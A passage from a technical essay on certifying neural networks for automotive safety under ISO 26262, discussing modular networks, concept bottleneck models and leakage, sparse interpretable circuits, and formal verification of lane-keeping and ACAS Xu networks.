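For example, a team could let night-time frames train only the first ten neurons in PilotNet's layer of 50, along with the weights into and out of them. If a night frame gives one of those weights a gradient of −0.4 and a weight elsewhere in the layer a gradient of −0.2, an update with a step size of 0.1 raises the first weight by 0.04 and leaves the second weight unchanged.

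This approach is attractive for safety engineering because developers choose how to divide the network before training, and the division doesn't have to follow the output classes. For example, they could route all frames with emergency vehicles to one region because a safety requirement mentions them. The requirement would then come before the implementation, as in the V model.

But routing only controls learning. The mask blocks a neuron's gradient without changing its output, so every neuron still runs on every frame. The daytime neurons can influence steering at night, and the ten night-time neurons can influence it by day unless the team prevents this. The night-time neurons will also learn whatever reduces the error on night frames, which could include a second copy of ordinary lane-keeping. Before calling them a night-driving component, the team would have to switch them off and check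 that only night driving got worse.

### Would such a module count as a component?

A module for one class has some of the properties expected under Part 6. Developers name its function before training, and they can run it alone and test it on labelled images, where the right answer is yes or no. Its specification is still partial, for the reason Salay and Czarnecki gave about pedestrians, and it still takes the whole image as input.

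The module boundaries are the harder problem, because safety requirements seldom follow class labels. "Brake for any person in the car's path" covers pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and a child on a scooter, so several modules would share it. The requirement also depends on where the person is, which no class module outputs. Conversely, the label "car" covers both a parked car and one approaching head-on, which require very different responses.

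A carmaker cannot develop some classes to a lower ASIL than others when the highest score decides the class, because a less rigorously developed module can then change the result. If a module for billboards scores an image at 0.9 and the pedestrian module scores it at 0.8, the image is classified as a billboard. A designer could avoid this by sending the pedestrian module's answer straight to the braking software whenever its score passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the other scores. The modules would then work as separate detectors, each with its own copy of any weights they share, so changing one could not alter another. However, any faults in those weights would be present in every copy, so an assessor could not treat the modules as independent.

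Replacing a module also requires retesting the whole system, because any image's label could change if the new module outscores the old winner or scores lower than the module it replaced. As long as the modules run separately, the other nine still give the same scores for the same images, so a developer can store those scores, run only the new module on the complete test set and count the votes again. This saves computation compared with retraining a monolithic network, where every score may change.

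None of these studies cuts a driving network into modules. The main difficulty with PilotNet is that it outputs one continuous number, so there are no classes to divide it by. Its size alone may not be an obstacle, because it has only 236 filters, while the larger networks that Qi and colleagues trained have about 4,000.

A developer could create classes by sorting steering commands into ranges such as "slightly left" and retraining the network as a classifier. The module for "slightly left" would respond to a gentle bend, a parked van on the right and a car that had drifted towards the shoulder. These situations have only the required steering in common, so the module would not be very cohesive. Many frames would also fall close to the border between two ranges, because roads curve gradually. The image networks of Lee and colleagues separated into modules least successfully near such borders.

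## Can a network be designed so that people can read how it decides?

Splitting a network into modules gives each piece a boundary, but reviewers still can't read the weights inside. Developers could instead choose a type of model that people can read. Salay and Czarnecki propose a requirement, MLMS1, that developers choose the type of model that "maximizes interpretability relative to the expressiveness required" to implement the function correctly. Developers who used a less interpretable model than the function needs would have to justify it in the safety case, the documented argument that the product is acceptably safe.

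Before choosing a model, developers would also have to assess whether the function needs machine learning. They should prefer a type of model that satisfies part of the specification by construction, unless this conflicts with MLMS1. A network with convolutional layers is an example, because these layers respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears in the image.

In the imaginary lane-keeping program, a developer could hardly justify a neural network for the controller, which needs only an ordinary formula, but could more easily justify one for the lane detector. Models such as Bayesian networks fall between a formula and a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki consider them readable because each node can stand for a quantity that people have defined, such as temperature in a weather forecast.

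MLMS1 is difficult to apply because nobody can calculate in advance how much expressiveness a perception task requires. A developer would have to build a readable model, measure how much worse it performs, and decide whether the difference matters for safety.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a network decide from values that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a network as two functions:

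ŷ = f(g(x)).

Here x is the image. The function g estimates a list of concepts, such as "pedestrian ahead", and f computes the decision ŷ from that list alone. Suppose an emergency braking network has three concepts, and training produces this rule for f, where 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking:

braking = 0.9 × pedestrian ahead + 0.6 × stopped car ahead − 0.2 × wet road.

If g estimates the concepts at 0.95, 0.10 and 0.80 for some frame, the braking value is about 0.76. A reviewer who sees that the "pedestrian" is a figure on a poster can set the first value to 0 and recalculate. The result is below zero, so the car wouldn't brake. The reviewer can also question the rule itself, for example whether the car should brake less for a pedestrian when the road is wet. UniAD also outputs named objects, but its planner works mainly from the unexplained numbers behind them.

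Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two functions, where c stands for the true concepts and y for the correct decision:

| Training | What developers minimise |
|---|---|
| Independent | The error of g(x) against c and, separately, the error of f(c) against y |
| Sequential | The error of g(x) against c first, then the error of f(g(x)) against y with g frozen |
| Joint | Error of f(g(x)) against y + λ × error of g(x) against c, adjusting both functions |

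In joint training, a large λ favours accurate concepts, and setting λ to zero produces an ordinary end-to-end network. Independent training suits ISO 26262 best because one team can develop g while another develops f, both working from the same list of concepts.

Koh and colleagues convert an existing network by resizing one layer so that it has one neuron per concept. PilotNet's last hidden layer already has ten neurons, so a developer with ten concepts would not need to resize it. The output would then depend on ten named values through 11 parameters, which an inspector could read in a minute. Most of the work would be labeling. NVIDIA's team got the correct steering without separate labeling by recording drivers, but people or other software would have to label every training frame with all ten concepts.

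Koh and colleagues tested the method on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. They also tested it on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Network | X-ray grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
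| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck cost nothing. On the birds, the independent version made over a third more errors than the ordinary network.

A bottleneck most clearly restores the principle of narrow interfaces. If developers round each concept to 0 or 1, a decision function with ten concepts has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and a tester can try all of them. However, the concept predictor for the x-rays was a single ResNet-18, a standard image network, that estimated all ten concepts together, so it has the same problems of size and cohesion as any other monolithic network.

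### How concepts leak

The rule above is readable only if "pedestrian ahead" means just that. Suppose a team trains a braking network jointly and forgets to include a concept for wet roads. The car needs to brake earlier in the wet, so training can reduce braking errors by encoding wetness in another concept. For example, the network could set "pedestrian ahead" to 0.7 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.9 for one on a wet road. Both values round to 1, so the concept predictor still scores 100% on pedestrians. But a reviewer who corrects a missed pedestrian by entering 1 will unknowingly make the network brake as if the road were wet.

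Researchers call this leakage. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed it on the knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained networks with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a model that received the true value of that concept. If the bottleneck carried only information about that concept, the networks shouldn't do much better than the model given its true value.

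| Model | Error with concept 1 only | Error with concept 10 only | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint network graded the x-rays almost as well as with all ten concepts. Its value for that concept evidently contained far more information about the arthritis grade than the concept itself does. The independent and sequential networks performed much like the model given the true concept values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended.

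Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to see which pixels each concept depended on, and found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. This evidence is weaker, because one of their methods, integrated gradients, can show an object's shape even in a network with random weights, and they themselves doubted that such methods suit the task. The whole-bird map also has a simpler explanation. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network could learn to recognise the species from the whole bird and then report the wing pattern usual for that species.

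In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when g is trained without any information about the final task. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, then chose "is a four" and "is a five" as the only concepts. Both are false for every remaining image, so they can't help tell odd digits from even ones. A network that tried to do so from only the estimated probabilities of the two concepts should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

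The reason is that a probability also shows how close an image comes to being a four. Some digits look more like a four than others, and the second network learned to use these small differences. In a car, the value for "pedestrian ahead" might be about 0.01 on motorways and 0.03 in towns. A decision function trained on such values could learn to drive differently in towns, even though the reviewer would read both values as "no pedestrian".

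Mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, gives leakage an exact meaning. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that a concept leaks when its estimated value has more mutual information with the task than its true value does. In the digit experiment, the true concepts carry 0 bits about whether a digit is odd. If odd and even digits are equally common, an accuracy of 69% requires at least

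1 + 0.69 × log₂ 0.69 + 0.31 × log₂ 0.31 ≈ 0.11 bits

for each image, out of the 1 bit that would settle the question. Parisini and colleagues also define leakage between concepts, where the value for one concept reveals too much about another.

An incomplete list of concepts is one of the main causes they identify. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it with a toy task that depends on three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time. The correct answer is yes if at least two are true, but the bottleneck includes only two of the three. If exactly one of these two is true, the honest answer is a coin toss. Half the yes cases and half the no cases are like this, so a randomly chosen yes case and no case will get the same score a quarter of the time. The best possible chance of ranking the pair correctly, counting a tie as half, is therefore

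1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

A network given the two true values got exactly that score. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts scored 0.999, because its values for those concepts also carried information about the missing concept into the decision.

If developers leave out a concept, they can't easily fix the problem by adding an unlabelled neuron. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, the extra neuron didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes learned parts of the labelled ones. Forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated didn't work either, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

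### Remedies for leakage

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the decision function. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data. Accuracy dropped to about 50%, as it should when the concepts contain no information about the answer.

Rounding alone doesn't fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image surprisingly well. For example, if a pedestrian detector often mistakes shop mannequins for people, its mistakes reveal that the car is on a shopping street. With independent training, however, the decision function learns only from true concept values, so it can't learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Parisini and colleagues treat rounding combined with independent training as free of leakage by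 definition.

This design reduces accuracy, as the bird results suggest. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes some of this loss to the decision function training on perfect concepts but having to work with noisy estimates. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a compromise by Marton Havasi and colleagues, who added a separate channel for information that the concepts miss. This helps keep other information out of the named concepts, but a reviewer would then have to deal with an unnamed input to the decision.

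Some newer designs accept more leakage in return for accuracy. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, and often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be less interpretable than the original design, because a longer list has more room for undeclared information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) supports this with a single training run of each design, in which leakage about the task was 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for a standard bottleneck.

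An energy-based design in the same comparison had a leakage score of only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts have nothing to leak. A safety assessor would therefore need proof that the decision depends on the concepts, as well as a low leakage score. High concept accuracy isn't enough either. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), accurate concepts can leak too, and the leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly affect the network's performance.

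None of these experiments tested whether people find faults more easily with a concept bottleneck. Koh and colleagues showed that correcting wrong concepts makes the final answer much more accurate, but a program made the corrections by copying in the true values. A radiologist would sometimes get a correction wrong, and a driver could not make one in the half second before a car brakes.

### A steering circuit with 19 neurons

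If a network is small enough, people may be able to follow it without named concepts. Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues tried this for lane keeping in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (2020). Their controller has 19 neurons and 253 connections, and its wiring imitates the nervous system of a small worm. Twelve neurons receive the inputs, six combine their signals, and the last one produces the steering command.

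Each neuron is more complicated than a ReLU. It has a value v that changes over time, according to an equation of this form:

C × dv/dt = g × (V₀ − v) + s₁ × (E₁ − v) + s₂ × (E₂ − v) + …

V₀ is the neuron's resting value, and g is how strongly it returns there. Each connection pulls v towards a target E with a strength s, which grows when the neuron at the other end is active. The constant C slows all changes. If the inputs stay constant, v settles at the average of V₀ and the targets, weighted by g and the connection strengths. For example, a neuron with V₀ = 0, g = 1 and one active connection with a target of 1 and a strength of 3 settles at 3/4. If a second connection with a target of −1 and a strength of 2 becomes active, the neuron settles at (3 − 2)/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 0.17. It also reacts faster, because the total pull has risen from 4 to 6.

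A patient engineer could trace how 19 such neurons produce a steering command, which is impossible with the thousands of neurons in a typical driving network. The controller therefore meets the principle of restricted component size. Lechner and colleagues tested it on recorded drives and in a real car, and reported that it performed better on disturbed camera images than much larger networks did. On this one task, the controller's small size did not appear to reduce its accuracy. The researchers who interpreted the neurons, by relating their activity to the car's movements, were the same ones who built the controller. Their work is a useful demonstration, but it doesn't show that an outside reviewer could find a fault.

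The controller also receives only 32 numbers for each camera image. The ordinary convolutional layers that compute these numbers contain nearly all of the network's weights. Nobody assigned the numbers a meaning. A reader might work out that the car steers left when the seventh number rises, but would have to study the convolutional layers to learn whether that number tracks the lane marking or a row of reflective posts. Lechner and colleagues trained the controller and the convolutional layers together, so retraining the network may also change what each number means.

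Because the neurons have memory, the steering command depends on recent frames as well as the current one, so testers need sequences of images instead of single frames. A developer could reduce the main problem by training the 32 features as named concepts, but the features would then be vulnerable to leakage, like any other bottleneck.

### Networks with most weights at zero

An ordinary network is hard to trace partly because every neuron has so many connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models without most of these connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a full network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

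The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. One was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of a piece of text. To measure how readable a model was, they searched for the smallest part of it that could still do each task:

1. They gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels that a layer reads from or writes to.
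2. They trained the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible. A node that was switched off stayed frozen at its average value.
3. They counted the remaining connections once the circuit reached an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models were, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the sign of another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that copies information from one place in the text to another, carries that sign to the end of the text, where the model picks the matching mark.

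This restores loose coupling more directly than any method in the previous section. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an engineer can list everything that could affect them. Circuits for more complex behaviour have more connections. A circuit for nested lists uses six channels with 283 connections, plus other components with another 1,217.

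Gao and colleagues also used the list circuit to find a fault. A list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. To detect the nesting, the circuit averages its signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but in 40 symbols they give only 0.05, which may be too low to trigger the second closing bracket. The researchers therefore predicted that the complete model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This successful prediction is the best evidence in this section that reading a network can reveal how it will behave. But the researchers had built the model themselves, spent roughly a day on each circuit, and chose three circuits that looked simple.

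Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Making a model sparser without making it larger also makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models reduce this trade-off, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A small driving network might be able to run in a car even if a readable version needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. For PilotNet, which has 27 million connections, that would be 81 to 810 billion multiplications a second at 30 frames a second, which is within the range of current automotive chips. But the 100 to 1,000 estimate comes from models that predict Python code, and it may not hold for camera images.

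### Do the circuits describe the real network?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) raises doubts about the pruning step. Drori repeated the experiment with short English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning program the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. The program can apparently assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

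In another test, which is more worrying for inspection, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name. The full model was right in 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that got nearly all of those sentences wrong. A reviewer who read such a circuit would report a serious fault that the full model doesn't have, and could just as easily miss one that it does have.

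Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gives smaller circuits, but perhaps less faithful ones. A developer should treat a circuit as a hypothesis and check its predictions on the complete network, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.

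Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem when comparing circuits between networks. An ordinary network and a sparse one seemed to use many of the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A carmaker that wants to show that a circuit survived retraining will therefore have to commit to an extraction and comparison procedure beforehand. Their results on separable parts were more encouraging. In a sparse model trained on logic proofs, removing the components used only for proofs that combine several rules made those proofs less accurate but largely spared proofs that need one rule.

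Another approach avoids pruning and explains one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

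recovery = 1 − (error with the weight partly restored − original error) / (error without the weight − original error).

Suppose removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.001, a recovery of 90%. The opposite test restores the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, and if the rule is good, the recovery should be very small. A rule passed if the recovery was at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and if the rule applied to no more than half the text.

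On new text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but an inspector would still have no explanation for at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They tested its readability by having a language model describe what a neuron responds to, then use that description alone to guess which of 20 new examples would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction error and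 50% by chance. The readable model needed eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary one, which is modest compared with Gao and colleagues' estimate.

This experiment comes closest to testing whether a reader can predict behaviour, but the reader was a language model and predicted the activity of one neuron at a time. A safety team could run the same test with human inspectors predicting steering commands.

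Scale is still a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the amount of computing required and the limit of tens of millions of weights as unsolved. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train leading models this way. They have instead tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people can study the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. In two early tests, changing a readable feature in the sparse model had the expected effect on the ordinary model. A carmaker could keep its efficient network this way, but would have to show that the two networks agree wherever safety depends on it.

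### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Cynthia Rudin, 2019) is the best-known argument that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. When data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Rudin also argued that many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be readable.

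The knee x-ray results seem to support her, since the bottlenecks there were as accurate as the ordinary network, but the bird results don't. On the birds, the ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for the joint bottleneck and 24.0% for the independent one. The independent bottleneck gives a fairer estimate of how much accuracy was lost by making the network readable, because joint training is the kind most prone to leakage, and part of the joint bottleneck's accuracy may come from undeclared information. The sparse language models could match ordinary ones only with far more computation.

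Rudin's argument depends on having meaningful features, but a camera image has only pixels. In Margeloiu and colleagues' table, a model given the true values of all ten concepts graded the x-rays with an error of 0.16. When networks had to estimate the concepts from the image, the error was at least 0.42. Most of the difficulty was in getting from pixels to concepts.

For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, so that the resemblance can justify the answer. A person can check whether two parts, such as wings, look alike. But the network compares them using features from ordinary convolutional layers, so it may match them for a reason the person can't detect, such as similar backgrounds.

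Under MLMS1, a carmaker could therefore probably justify using an unreadable network to find lanes and pedestrians, at least until a readable one performs as well. An unreadable network would be much harder to justify for planning, because a planner's inputs can be distances and speeds, and several handwritten planners beat UniAD's learned one in Look's experiment.

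## Does a modular design make formal verification easier?

Testing checks a program on some of its inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program behaves as specified for every permitted input. Part 6 recommends formal verification for units at ASIL C and D. The number of possible states grows quickly with a program's size. A program with ten yes-or-no variables has at most 1,024 states, but one with 50 can have more than 10¹⁵. In *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013) describe this "state explosion" as the main challenge for verifying large systems. Compositional verification addresses it by working on one component at a time. This is the compositional analysis that Salay and colleagues gave as a reason for decomposition.

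### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers give each component a contract that lists the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. They prove that each component satisfies its contract, and then that the contracts together imply that the system is safe.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for combining the proofs. It concerns a system with two parts, M₁ and M₂. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The rule is:

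If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

Here "true" means that the proof needs no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two parts running together. In a lane-keeping system, M₁ could be the controller and the car's motion, and M₂ the camera and the lane-finding network. P would be the property that the car stays near the lane centre, and A the assumption that the measured position is accurate to within 20 centimetres.

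### A lane-keeping proof

Let e be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and d the error in measuring it. The network reports e + d, and the controller moves the car back by a fraction k of that distance. The next offset is

e′ = e − k(e + d) = (1 − k)e − kd.

Suppose that |d| ≤ ε on every frame and that the car is currently within r of the centre. If 0 < k ≤ 1, then

|e′| ≤ (1 − k)r + kε.

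The right-hand side is a weighted average of r and ε, so it can't exceed r if r ≥ ε. A car that starts within r of the centre therefore stays within r. With k = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the next offset is at most 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 metres. The bound after that is 0.275 metres, and later bounds approach 0.2 metres.

The network may be this accurate only near the lane centre, because the camera's view is unfamiliar once the car has drifted. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) therefore defines a perception contract as an error bound that depends on the true state, and notes that earlier work used such contracts for lane keeping. In this example, the contract might limit the error to 0.2 metres when the car is within 0.5 metres of the centre.

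The two contracts now depend on each other, but the proof isn't circular because it proceeds frame by frame. The car starts within 0.5 metres, so the first measurement is accurate, so the next position is also within 0.5 metres, and so on.

### When the perception bound fails

No one can yet prove such a bound for every image a road might produce, but testers can measure how often it holds. Suppose it holds on 99% of frames, independently. At 10 frames a second, the chance that it holds for a whole minute is

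0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024,

or about 0.24%. The safety proof would hardly ever cover a full minute of driving.

Bad frames are probably not independent, though, because consecutive frames show almost the same road. Low sun or a worn lane marking can spoil dozens of frames in a row. If the bad frames came in runs of 60, there would be about one run every ten minutes, and roughly nine minutes in ten would have no bad frames.

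When a bound is violated, the proof no longer applies, but the car doesn't necessarily leave its lane. Suppose the car can be 0.85 metres off centre before a wheel touches the line, and one measurement is wrong by a metre. A car that had settled within 0.2 metres of the centre would move to 0.6 metres at most. If the next measurement was accurate, the car would be back within 0.4 metres. But three such errors in a row, all in the same direction, could take it to 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.9 metres, which is over the line. Recovery also depends on the network working at 0.6 metres, which a contract that only covers offsets up to 0.5 metres doesn't guarantee.

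A k of 0.5 is unrealistic at 10 frames a second, because no car can halve its offset in a tenth of a second. With k = 0.05, one bad frame would raise the limit only from 0.20 to 0.24 metres, and it would take 33 bad frames in a row to reach the line. Isolated errors would then be almost harmless, but long runs of errors would be dangerous, and a 99% success rate doesn't show which kind occurs. For this reason, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a search for sequences of images that make the whole system fail, not just its vision network.

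### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Some learned components are small enough to verify directly. The best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn, or strong right turn. Its developers began with a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, tried replacing it with one neural network, and then replaced that network with 45 smaller ones to speed up the lookup.

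Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It also has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total, and about 13,000 parameters.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used these networks to test a new verification program. To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If every ReLU's state is known, the network is a linear formula and a standard algorithm called simplex can finish the search. Trying every combination of states would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ searches. Reluplex avoids most of them in two ways:

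- It calculates limits on each ReLU's input. For example, if x and y lie between 0 and 1, the sum 2x − y + 3 is never below 2, so that ReLU is always on.
- It lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily and repairs them later. It considers the on and off cases separately only after five repairs to the same ReLU.

Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs into cases often settled all the others. The results were:

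| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" gets a good score | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved |
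| Six properties that each concern a single network | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 counterexample, 1 timed out |

The reported times add up to about ten days. The proofs for an aircraft directly ahead took eight minutes each on average, but one of the single-network proofs took 50 hours.

Katz and colleagues judged 35 of the counterexamples acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The remaining one was a genuine disagreement with the lookup table, and they planned to fix it by retraining. Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

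Research on verifying neural networks supports Part 6's principle of restricted size. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time taken by any known method grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. They also tried to prove that small changes to any input cause only small changes in the network's scores, but succeeded only with small networks. The proof requires two copies of the network side by side, which means 600 ReLUs for an ACAS Xu network.

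However, the study doesn't show how much the split helped, because Katz and colleagues report no results for the single network that the 45 networks replaced.

### What current verifiers can prove

ACAS Xu is now a routine benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days.

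The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems across the 16 regular benchmarks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The judges found no wrong answers. It had the best or joint best score on every regular benchmark, including ACAS Xu, when the judges allowed for tiny rounding errors. Like Reluplex, it calculates bounds and splits hard cases, but it runs on graphics processors and handles many more types of network.

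The competition also shows how the properties change as networks and their inputs grow:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the programs try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety conditions for every state in a bounded space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | The same label after a camera movement of, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
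| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

One of the two conditions in the first row is that a system starting in the safe set stays there, which the lane-keeping proof showed for |e| ≤ r. If a controller has only a few inputs, a verifier can try to prove this for the whole operating range. For image networks, the properties usually cover only small changes to one image. A verifier might prove that PilotNet's steering hardly changes when the pixels of one recorded frame change slightly, but a carmaker would need much more for a contract about driving. Splitting off a controller with a few meaningful inputs makes that part much easier to verify, but the perception network remains as difficult to verify as before.

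Engineers should prove a slightly stricter bound than the system needs, because computers can round numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another for this reason. When the judges accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of answers they counted as wrong rose from 5 to 17 for the second-place program, NeuralSAT, and from 0 to 19 for NNV. Engineers could also run a second verifier, since verifiers have bugs too.

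### What the split leaves unproved

Each ACAS Xu proof covers one network, but an encounter between two aircraft can involve several. As the time to loss of separation falls, the system switches to the next network. Two neighbouring networks could both pass all their checks and still give opposite advice for the same positions, one a strong left turn and the other a strong right. With nine time values and five possible values for the previous advice, there are 40 such pairs of networks. A verifier would have to analyse both networks in a pair together to rule out a contradiction, which removes much of the benefit of splitting them.

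The system's own advice also determines which network runs next. Proving that every network gives reasonable advice at a single moment doesn't prove that the sequence of advice is reasonable. The aircraft might keep alternating between left and right turns without getting out of the way. Katz and colleagues didn't prove that following the advice avoids collisions, and suggested combining their method with a model of how the aircraft move.

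Modularity can even make verification harder. Another benchmark in the 2025 competition comes from a database index. The index was originally a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determined which one ran next. Verification programs handled this switch poorly or not at all, so the benchmark's creators replaced the tree with one larger, monolithic network. A lane-keeping system in which perception and control both run on every frame doesn't have this problem, because it has no such switch.

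### Deriving the contract from the rest of the system

The lane-keeping example assumed an error bound of 0.2 metres. Engineers can instead start from the safety requirement and calculate how accurate the network has to be. If the car must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre, the condition r ≥ ε allows errors of up to 0.5 metres. Deriving the accuracy requirement from the controller and the car's motion helps with the problem, raised by Salay and Czarnecki, that nobody can fully specify perception.

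Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this calculation for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. TaxiNet has five convolutional layers and fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons, the same as PilotNet, but PilotNet outputs a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers worked in four steps:

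1. They divided distances and headings into intervals and described the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states.
2. They checked that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. A failure here would reveal a fault in the controller.
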